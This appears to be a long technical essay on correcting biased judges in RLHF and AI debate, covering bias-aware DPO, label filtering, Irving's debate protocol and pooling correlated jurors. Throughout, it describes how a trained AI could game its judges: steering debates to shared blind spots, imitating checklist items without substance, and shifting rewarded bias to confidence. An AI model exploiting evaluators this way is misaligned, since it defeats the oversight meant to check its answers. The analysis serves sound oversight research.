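Suppose a judge has log-odds of 0.62 of picking the right side of a debate, which is an accuracy of 65%, and also leans towards side A by 0.35. When A is right, the judge picks A with log-odds of 0.62 + 0.35, or 72.5% of the time. When B is right, the judge still picks A 43.3% of the time. If each side is right in half of the debates, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{A right}\mid\text{verdict A}) = \frac{0.725}{0.725+0.433} \approx 63\% \qquad P(\text{B right}\mid\text{verdict B}) = \frac{0.567}{0.567+0.275} \approx 67\%$$

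A verdict for B deserves slightly more trust because it goes against the lean. The correction is small, and even doubling the lean to 0.70 moves the two figures only to 60% and 69%.

The base rate matters more. If A is right in 80% of debates, A has an 87% chance of being right when the verdict is for A, but B has only a 34% chance of being right when the verdict is for B. When the judge's lean comes from speaking order, the developer can hold the base rate at 50% by assigning the order at random. When the lean comes from jargon, the base rate is the share of jargon-using sides that are right, which can change as the AI learns.

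These probabilities can replace the usual win-or-loss labels in reward-model training. If $t$ is the probability that A is right, the loss for one comparison is

$$L = -t\,\ln\sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-t)\,\ln\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

Ordinary training sets $t$ to 1 for the chosen answer, so a single verdict keeps pushing the two scores apart. With $t$ at 0.63, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 0.5.

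*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a different soft label, the share of annotators who prefer an answer. If seven out of ten prefer A, $t$ is 0.7. This preserves disagreement, but if all ten annotators like long answers, the 0.7 includes that bias. Averaging bias-corrected labels ignores the added evidence from several verdicts that agree. If ten verdicts for A are each corrected to 63%, their average is still 63%, but if the verdicts are independent, the probability that A is right is above 99%. The developer therefore has to combine the verdicts on a question before making the label, which is harder when the judges share errors.

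### Putting the bias term inside the loss

The developer can also let training estimate the bias. *BA-DPO* does this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model. It gives annotator $k$ a bias $\theta_k$ towards answers with a chosen attribute:

$$P(k \text{ picks A}) = \sigma\big(u + \theta_k\,(g_A - g_B)\big)$$

Here $u$ is the difference in quality that the model is learning, and $g$ is 1 for an answer with the attribute and 0 for one without it. With $\theta_k$ at 0.35 and $u$ at zero, a verdict that follows the bias gets a weight of 0.41 in training, and one that goes against it gets 0.59. If both answers have the attribute, the weight is 0.50, as in ordinary DPO.

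In one test, the experimenters added signatures to answers and simulated 60 annotators who mostly favoured certain names. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of a woman's name from 50% to 96% in the smaller of two language models, while the corrected version kept it to about 55%. Across both models and two attributes, the correction removed 81–95% of the shift.

With real annotators, DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer, and the correction removed about half of the increase. Nobody knows how much of the increase came from bias, so half could be too little or too much. The paper also proves that the votes can be used to estimate only how annotators' biases differ from each other, because raising every $\theta_k$ by the same amount and lowering the value of the attribute to match changes no predicted vote. By default, the method keeps the attribute about as common as it was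 before training, which is a choice about what the AI should do and can't be justified from the verdicts.

### When the correction is wrong

Suppose length adds 0.35 per hundred words to the judges' scores, and the developer subtracts 0.25. Padding still raises the AI's score, but the AI now needs 350 extra words to gain what 100 words gained before. If the developer subtracts 0.50 instead, the AI can raise its score by cutting words, including useful ones. Something similar happened with R-DPO, a length correction that *BA-DPO* used for comparison. It removed 77–89% of the added length, but the trained models then seemed to favour the shorter answer when lengths differed.

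Simpler corrections can fail in another way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Robust DPO, which assumes that every verdict has the same known chance $f$ of being wrong:

$$L = \frac{(1-f)\,L_{\text{recorded}} - f\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2f}$$

With $f$ at 10%, the method multiplies the loss for the recorded verdict by 1.13 and subtracts 0.13 times the loss for the opposite verdict. At 35%, the multipliers are 2.17 and 1.17, so chance patterns in a small dataset have a much larger effect. At 50%, the formula divides by zero. A single $f$ also doesn't describe the leaning judge, who is wrong 27.5% of the time when A is right and 43.3% when B is. Using a separate rate for each case would fix this, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that methods based on estimated error rates can be brittle because the rates are hard to identify.

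Even an accurate correction covers only the features in the judge model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model with and without a penalty for length. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the language model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither the rise in confidence nor the fall in accuracy. One plausible reason is that hedging makes answers longer, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers.

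Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful bias correction from one that moves the bias to another feature or overcorrects, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. The outcome also depends on which AI is later trained against the corrected reward. They recommend optimising at least two different starting models against that reward, using best-of-N selection or a short training run, and then measuring accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough of this evidence. Their test can still miss bias that moves to a feature the developer doesn't measure.

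Another option is to limit what the reward model can learn. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds the reward from a fixed list of criteria. When fitted to preferences from a language model that had been told to discourage sycophancy, the reward still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Forcing the weights of undesirable behaviours to be zero or negative prevents this, but someone must decide in advance which behaviours are undesirable.

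### Discarding and down-weighting verdicts

If judges are unreliable under certain conditions, the developer can drop verdicts made under those conditions, or give them less weight, without estimating the bias. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests giving less weight to annotators who contradict themselves, and to items that produce inconsistent answers or whose verdicts change with the wording of the question.

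This works only if someone recorded the conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long periods of stressful work may change what annotators reward. If annotators under the same pressure shift in the same direction, averaging won't remove the effect. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and proposes a test, but most preference datasets lack the records of breaks, workload and earlier tasks that the test would need.

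Filtering can remove a large part of a dataset. The makers of *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 38% of their samples, including 15% on which annotators couldn't agree. Disagreement seems a natural reason to drop a question, but it mostly identifies random error. Suppose judges are each right 70% of the time on 80 ordinary questions and 20% of the time on 20 misleading ones. Three independent judges answer every question, and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts:

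| | Majority verdict on every question | Unanimous verdicts only |
|---|---|---|
| Questions kept | 100 | 40 |
| Misleading questions, as a share of those kept | 20% | 26% |
| Labels that are correct | 65% | 69% |
| Wrong labels that come from misleading questions | 51% | 83% |

The filtered labels are more accurate overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors is systematic. An AI can learn the systematic errors more easily because fewer random ones obscure them.

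Letting a model choose the verdicts can introduce that model's errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used reward models to decide which human preferences to keep and which to reverse. People agreed with 86% of the verdicts that its best pair of models kept and 92% of those the pair reversed. With a weaker reward model, the figures were 69% and 57%. Testing a model on cases it helped select can also be circular. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) sampled cases where Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the original labels, had people relabel them, and then tested Claude on the result. The paper warns that this may affect Claude's score.

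Filtering on conditions fixed before the verdict, such as the time of day, is safer than filtering on the verdict itself. Dropping every verdict for a longer answer would leave only verdicts for shorter ones. Even a filter that ignores the verdict can change the mix of questions. If late-shift verdicts are unreliable and half of the verdicts on programming come from late shifts, dropping the late-shift verdicts halves the weight of programming. Counting each remaining programming verdict twice restores the balance, provided that the late shifts didn't get a different kind of programming question.

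### Changing the judging task

Sometimes the developer can remove the trigger for an error instead of correcting its effects. Speaking order is the easiest case, because alternating it works however strongly the order sways the judges.

*OSCAR* (2026) measures the effect of order in LLM judges by showing the same judge the same two answers in both orders. For each matched pair of verdicts,

$$d = Y_{AB} + Y_{BA} - 1$$

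where $Y$ is 1 if the judge picks the answer shown first and 0 otherwise. A judge who picks the same answer both times scores 0, one who always picks the first position scores 1, and one who always picks the second scores −1. People would remember the first viewing, so an experimenter should show each order to different people and compare averages.

Showing answers in an unbalanced order can distort a ranking. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) analysed MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 compares chatbots' answers. GPT-4 tended to favour the second answer, and one chatbot, claude-v1, appeared second far more often than first, which gave it an advantage. Balancing the order would have removed this advantage without a statistical model.

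A word limit does something similar for length, but it also shortens explanations. Checklists and explicit criteria are meant to change how judges weigh the arguments. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges rate the evidence, the logic and the replies to counter-arguments before they choose a side. In their detective-story experiment, judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right more often than the others (77% against 46%), but nobody has tested whether telling judges to focus on such evidence would help.

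Liu and colleagues also note that checklists have reduced variation between judges in court. But a checklist can make judges consistent without making them right. In the earlier lens-model example, a perfectly consistent judge with the wrong weights did much worse than an equally consistent judge with the right weights. The AI can also learn from a published checklist what to imitate. If judges have to tick "answers the counter-argument", training may produce speeches that mention counter-arguments without answering them.

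The evidence for warning judges is weaker. In the same experiment, judges who recognised a device tended to vote against the side using it, but nobody had warned them, so this doesn't show that a warning would help. A warned judge may also distrust jargon when the side using it is right. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which generic warnings and labels on AI content were not enough.

### Training judges to fit the model

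Developers can also try to make judges behave as the judge model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple driving game. The driver loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin, and gains 50 for reaching the goal. People watched two short stretches of driving and picked the better one.

RLHF algorithms usually assume that people compare the points earned within each stretch of play. People may instead compare regret, meaning how far each stretch falls short of the best possible play. Suppose one driver makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1, while another makes three moves towards the goal, for −3. The first driver has more points but now needs six more moves than the second to reach the goal. Those moves lose six points and the coins earned only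 two, so the detour loses four points overall and the second driver has less regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards each way of judging and compared them with a control group:

| Intervention | People per group | Moved towards points? | Moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the points or regret on screen | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
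| Training, then judging a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Slightly (not significant) |

The on-screen figures show that people can be influenced, but the experimenter must already know the true rewards to use them. Training is more practical, although learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game seems to have tired people out. The control group also already judged largely by regret, which left less room for improvement.

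The easiest intervention was to reword the question, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to get people to judge by points and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to get them to judge by regret. But in a version of the game with random teleportation, a question designed to encourage a third way of judging significantly shifted people towards regret instead.

Ten people per group is a small sample, and the tests compare individual choices rather than people, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty. A closer fit to the assumed model also didn't always help. An algorithm that learned from people trained to count points did comparatively poorly at recovering the true rewards, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to an identifiability problem with the points model. They also note that points and regret usually give the same result when people compare single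 chatbot replies, so the findings apply more directly to long tasks.

Changing the task usually takes less work than modelling the judge when the experimenter can stop the AI from controlling what triggers the bias, as with speaking order. It is also safer, because it doesn't depend on an estimate that may stop being true after more training. But it can't correct verdicts that people have already given, and no rule about format will remove a judge's false belief about laptop batteries. Interventions such as checklists also need their own experiments. With one verdict per judge, showing that a checklist raises accuracy from 65% to 75% takes about 330 judges per group. If the checklist works, the developer also has to refit the judge model, because the judges now decide differently.

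### Tolerating errors in unknown places

Irving's debate protocol needs no description of the judge's biases. It starts from the ε assumption, that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob gets an extra power:

1. Bob chooses a rule $R$ that marks some possible questions for the judge as rejected.
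2. The rule may reject at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from the distribution $\mu$, so $\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[R(x)=1] \le \varepsilon$.
3. Whenever the debate puts a rejected question to the judge, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

If the judge's errors would let Alice win with a false claim, Bob can reject just the questions the judge gets wrong and supply the right answers. He can also lie, so Alice needs an argument that still holds whichever answers he changes. Irving showed that, if both players have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when such an argument exists.

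Suppose $\mu$ gives equal weight to 1,000 questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. If Alice's case depends on one answer about batteries, Bob overwrites it and wins. If she has 15 separate answers that would each prove her claim, at least five survive and she wins. The protocol therefore protects against false claims by rejecting true ones that have too little independent support.

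How much protection this gives depends on $\mu$. In the earlier laptop example, 1% of the questions buyers normally ask were about battery care, and the judge was wrong about all of them. If $\mu$ is this natural distribution, Bob can overwrite every answer about battery care. This stops Alice from exploiting the judge's false belief, but it also stops her from winning with a true claim that depends on battery care. If $\mu$ is the induced distribution, where half of the questions concern battery care, Bob can overwrite only one in 50 of those answers. The judge's error rate is then 50%, so the protocol's assumption is false.

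A comment on Irving's post gives a more extreme version of the first problem. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular computer program ever stops running. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can overwrite every useful answer. Alice could then win only by proving her claim without the judge.

The protocol also requires Bob to fix his rule in advance, because otherwise he could reject whichever answer hurt him. But a rule covering every possible question is far too large to write down. Irving instead saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the debaters know the claim. Before each question to the judge, the protocol asks Cliff whether to reject it, and resets Cliff to the saved state every time so his answers can't depend on how the debate is going. To check that Cliff stays within the limit, the protocol also asks him about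 random questions from $\mu$. If the limit is 1%, about 800 random questions give an 80% chance of catching a Cliff who rejects 2%.

Cliff has to anticipate the whole debate at the start, which could be very hard. Irving considers building up Cliff's rule as the debate moves into smaller questions, but the same question can reach the judge from different branches, so there is no simple way to divide the allowance between the branches. Debaters' limited ability is also a problem, because Cliff can reject only questions he can recognise and might miss errors with no pattern. Irving expects that a useful result still holds for such debaters, but he isn't confident.

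### Reporting adjusted scores

A developer who uses verdicts to evaluate an AI should report the score before and after adjustment, because the adjustment can be wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a method for LLM judges that also works for people. If a judge accepts a share $p$ of an AI's answers, the adjusted accuracy is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

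where $q_1$ is the share of correct answers the judge accepts and $q_0$ is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects. With $q_1$ at 90% and $q_0$ at 70%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%.

The adjusted score is less certain than the raw score. If the judge assessed 1,000 answers, the raw score has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the developer estimated $q_1$ and $q_0$ from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the adjusted score has a margin of about ten. Treating $q_1$ and $q_0$ as exactly known would give a margin of only about five points, half what it should be. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty, which in this example is the wrong answers.

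Comparing two AIs is riskier, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had an LLM judge mark biology answers from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate:

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
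| Adjusted, with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Adjusted, with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Sharing the error rates made the wrong conclusion look even stronger. PPI++ starts from each model's true accuracy on a labelled sample and uses the judge only to refine it, so a poor judge distorts the estimate less. It correctly identified the most accurate model but overestimated its lead.

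The warning sign was $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting this figure for each model and the difference between them, with intervals for both, and making weaker claims when the figures look bad. Good figures don't guarantee a good estimate, however. In mathematics, where the two models were almost tied, the difference in judge quality was small enough to be due to chance, but using the same error rates for both models still led to the confident but false conclusion that Qwen was ahead.

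For rankings, the report should show how many positions depend on the adjustment. When Katoch and colleagues adjusted the MT-Bench ranking for position, length and favouritism towards the judge's own family of models, about one pair of chatbots in ten changed order. They had no ground truth to show that the new order was better. Puzzlingly, the adjustment moved models from the judge's own family up, although they report that the judge favoured that family.

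The last thing to report is how large an unmodelled bias would have to be to reverse the conclusion. *Quantitative bias analysis in practice*, a review of methods from epidemiology, explains that analysts can't estimate the strength of an unmeasured factor from the data, so they have to take plausible values from other studies or use the measured factors as a guide.

Suppose that, after adjustment, system A wins 57% of 600 comparisons with system B, with an interval from 53% to 61%. A's lead is 0.28 in log-odds. A feature found in all of A's answers and none of B's would account for the whole lead if it added 0.28 to the judges' log-odds of choosing an answer. If the feature were only 40 percentage points more common in A's answers, it would have to add about 0.70.

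*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends doing the same calculation for the end of the interval nearest to no effect, naming specific factors that could be responsible, and comparing the result with known effects. At 53%, a bias of 0.12 would make the result a tie. The devices in the detective-story debates had an average effect of about 0.35, so if A's answers all contained such a device and B's didn't, the device could account for A's entire lead.

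## Pooling judges whose errors are correlated

A developer who has no model of the judges can instead pool verdicts from several of them. Five verdicts on a question cost five times as much as one, but the developer doesn't have to find out which cues sway people or by how much. Pooling is a good substitute for a judge model when judges make different mistakes. If they make the same ones, extra judges add little, and they make the pooled verdict worse on questions that mislead most people.

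### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how accurate a majority vote is. Suppose an odd number of judges, $n$, choose between two answers, each judge is right with probability $p$, and their votes are independent. The majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The probability that a majority of independent judges is correct rises towards 1 as more judges join if each judge's accuracy $p$ is above one half, and falls towards 0 if $p$ is below one half. A majority of five such judges, each 65% accurate, is correct about 76% of the time.

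Independence requires that, once we know the correct answer, learning that one judge got it wrong does not change the probability that another did. Even judges who have never met fail this condition if they all read the same misleading speech or learned the same outdated rule about laptop batteries.

### A blind spot that all the judges share

Suppose a fifth of the questions concern batteries. All five judges are only 20% accurate on those and 76% accurate on the rest, so each is still right about 65% of the time. A majority of the five is right on 91% of the other questions and 6% of the battery questions, which averages about 74%. A developer who tested the jury on the normal mix of questions would see a gain of nine points over a single judge, nearly as much as Condorcet's formula predicts.

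The gain disappears if an AI learns to steer debates towards batteries:

| Share of questions about batteries | One judge is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 74% | 80% |
| 50% | 48% | 48% | 50% |
| 80% | 31% | 23% | 20% |
| 100% | 20% | 6% | Almost never |

Once slightly more than half of the questions concern batteries, one judge is better than five. The jury also gives the AI more reason to steer debates toward batteries, because moving a debate from an ordinary question to a battery question raises the wrong side's chance of winning by 85 percentage points with five judges, compared with 56 points with one.

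Unanimity is a weaker safeguard when judges share a blind spot. If five judges with 65% accuracy were independent, 96% of their unanimous verdicts would be right. With the shared blind spot, the figure is 75%, and it drops to 44% if the AI steers half of the debates to batteries. *When consensus acquits* argues that the standard theory of collective verdicts assumes independent judges and therefore treats every extra vote to convict as further evidence of guilt. The paper objects that this ignores the possibility that someone has captured the panel. An AI that has found a blind spot common to all the judges has captured the panel in much the same way.

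### Correcting for correlated votes

The beta-binomial model replaces independence with an assumption about how questions differ. Each question has its own probability that a judge gets it right, and these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with mean $p$. The curve's spread depends on ρ, the correlation between two judges' errors on the same question. The chance that exactly $k$ of $K$ judges are right is then

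$$P(k) = \binom{K}{k}\,\frac{B(k+\alpha,\;K-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}, \qquad \alpha = ps,\quad \beta = (1-p)s,\quad s = \frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

where $B$ is the beta function. Adding up $P(k)$ for every $k$ above $K/2$ gives the majority's accuracy. For five judges who are each 65% accurate:

| Error correlation ρ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 76% | 73% | 70% | 67% | 65% |

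With ρ at 0.2, even an unlimited number of judges would level off at 75%.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) tested this correction on juries of language models. Each jury consisted of several verdicts sampled from one model as it compared pairs of AI responses. On two sets of comparisons, predictions that assumed independence missed the jury's real accuracy by a median of 7.8 and 9.3 percentage points. The beta-binomial predictions missed by a median of 0.8 and 0.4 points, and always by less than 2.

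On the harder set, the error correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.97. A small Qwen model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, whereas five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. Yang and colleagues estimated ρ from the votes of the same juries whose accuracy they were predicting, so their result supports the shape of the formula but doesn't show how well it would forecast a jury's accuracy on new questions.

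Sampling one model repeatedly is an extreme case, but mixing models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

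$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. If the models' votes had been independent, the predicted accuracy would have been about 94%. More complex methods of combining the votes, including the Dawid–Skene model, closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy on any of four datasets. *SLMJury* (2026) found a similar result with smaller models that marked answers as correct or incorrect. The best jury of three scored 89.61%, and the best single judge scored 89.55%.

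The beta-binomial correction can also be too pessimistic. In the battery example, where ρ is 0.22, it predicts that a jury of five will be right 70% of the time, but the true figure is 74%. The correction assumes that questions range smoothly from easy to misleading, whereas these judges are good at everything except one topic. A developer who knew only ρ also could not tell that the jury fails almost completely on that topic.

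### Estimating the correlation between human judges

To estimate ρ for people, an experimenter needs several judges on each question and has to know the right answers. If judges are right a share $p$ of the time, and two judges of the same question are both wrong a share $w$ of the time, then

$$\rho = \frac{w-(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

In the battery example, two independent judges would both be wrong on 12% of questions. The shared blind spot raises this to 17%, which gives the correlation of 0.22. The judges need not all answer the same questions, because the experimenter can average over the pairs who have questions in common. Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 questions with nine models on each. An experiment with only two or three people per question would probably need more questions.

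Agreement between judges can't replace the answer key because good judges and misled ones can produce the same pattern of votes, as with the Dawid–Skene model. If the judges were right on 80% of battery questions instead of 20%, they would split 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 just as often.

Using the majority's view as the answer key hides errors that most judges share. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for the nine models. But that comparison treated whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen as the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make counted as correct. We can therefore learn little from the estimate about the errors that an AI could exploit.

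ρ also depends on the mix of questions. If only 1% of the test questions concerned batteries, ρ would be 0.02, and five judges would seem to be worth 4.7 independent votes. If the AI then steered every debate to batteries, all the questions would be equally misleading, so ρ would be zero, but the jury would be right only 6% of the time. Developers should therefore repeat the measurement on debates from the trained AI and check accuracy by topic as well as ρ.

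### Debate judged by a jury

Voudouris proposes that a jury of people could replace the single judge of a debate, but warns that combining their verdicts can amplify error when jurors share a bias.

How much sharing is too much depends on the jury. Suppose some of five jurors have the battery blind spot and are 20% accurate on a battery question, while the others are 76% accurate:

| Jurors with the blind spot | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
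|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average juror is right | 76% | 65% | 54% | 42% | 31% | 20% |
| Majority is right | 91% | 79% | 59% | 32% | 14% | 6% |

Voting helps when the average juror is more likely to be right than wrong on a given question, and hurts when the average juror is less likely to be. Jurors' accuracy over all questions isn't enough to tell whether voting will help, because the AI can influence which questions reach them.

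Now suppose each juror has a blind spot on a different fifth of the questions. Every juror is still about 65% accurate overall, but only one has a blind spot on any given question. The majority is right 79% of the time wherever the AI steers the debate, so the AI gains nothing by steering. Real blind spots will overlap more, since people learn from the same schools and websites, and an AI trained to win will look for the overlaps.

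A jury could also replace the single judge in Irving's protocol, which tolerates wrong answers to a limited share of questions. A jury whose members have different blind spots would get fewer questions wrong than a single judge. But if all the jurors have the same blind spot on a fifth of the questions, adding more jurors can't bring the share of wrong answers below a fifth.

### Experiments with panels

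*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested several kinds of panel on AI debates about little-known scientific developments. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues formed 72 voting groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. Most of these people also discussed the debate in a chat room, either with other people or with two language models arguing for opposite answers, but their votes are the verdicts they gave before that discussion.

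| Panel | Right before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Confidence-weighted vote, same groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Discussion between people, 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two language models, 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The figures for discussion are for individual verdicts, and those for voting are for groups. Only the two voting methods improved significantly.

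Most of the rise from 45.8% to 65.3% comes from the debate, not the pooling. The 216 people in these groups improved by 13 points individually. When individual accuracy is close to 50%, a majority vote of three independent people multiplies any change in it by about 1.5, which would turn 13 points into 19.5. The majority vote improved by 19.4 points, although with so few groups the close match could be luck. Weighting by confidence gave the right answer in two more groups than plain voting, both before and after the debate, so there is little evidence that the weighting itself helped.

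Shared beliefs still affected accuracy. Groups in which most members began with a false general view of the topic went from 19.4% to 41.7% correct by majority vote. Groups in which most members began with a true view went from 66.7% to 83.3%.

After human jurors talked with each other for three to ten minutes, their accuracy was almost unchanged but their average confidence had risen from 66 to 71, so a developer would have been wrong to treat the rise in confidence as a sign of progress.

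Carro and colleagues also ran panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, some with an induced true belief and some with a false one. Judges followed the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of three, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, these rates were 54% and 5%, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

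Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58.3% to 64.3%, in panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models. Those judges also had different demographic personas, so the improvement could come from the personas, the models or both. Carro and colleagues call all their panel results preliminary. They didn't test voting in mixed panels, and no subject expert checked the statements. Their debaters argued for fixed statements and couldn't search for the judges' weak points, so the experiments don't show how a jury would cope with an AI that steers its judges.

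### Choosing a jury

Small juries get much of the available benefit of pooling. If each judge is 65% accurate and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.2, three judges together reach 69% accuracy and five reach 70%. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, expanding language-model panels from three members to seven made no reliable difference to final accuracy. A developer with a fixed budget for training data will often do better to buy verdicts on new questions than a sixth verdict on an old one, while still having several judges assess some questions to measure the correlation.

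For pooling to work, jurors need to make mistakes on different questions, and labels such as a model's company are a poor guide to whether they do. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies. If the jurors are people, a developer can ask about their beliefs before the debate and avoid filling the jury with those who share a misconception. This requires knowing which beliefs mislead people on which questions, which is already a simple judge model. Pooling can replace a detailed model of each judge, but the developer probably still needs this knowledge of what judges have in common.

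It makes sense to record jurors' private verdicts before any discussion, because the developer can then count those votes even if the discussion only spreads the majority's view. Forcing a consensus seems like a bad idea, based on evidence from language models. Discussion may be more useful when jurors know different things, because jurors who have all read the same debate have less to tell each other.

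Nussim argues in *Averaging Judges* that court panels should combine their members' probabilities instead of voting. If three jurors give answer A probabilities of 90%, 45% and 45%, A loses the vote by two to one but has an average probability of 60%. Averaging is safer than adding the jurors' log-odds, which treats each juror as an independent source of evidence. If five jurors all reach 70% after reading the same debate, adding their log-odds gives 99%.

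Either method works only if confident jurors are right more often. Confident people were right more often in Carro and colleagues' experiment, but confident detective-story judges were not. Among language models with an induced false belief, a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in only 10–37% of comparisons, so weighting by confidence would favour the errors. Training against a confidence-weighted jury also rewards an AI for making the jurors it misleads more certain, so the developer has to keep checking jurors' confidence against known answers throughout training.
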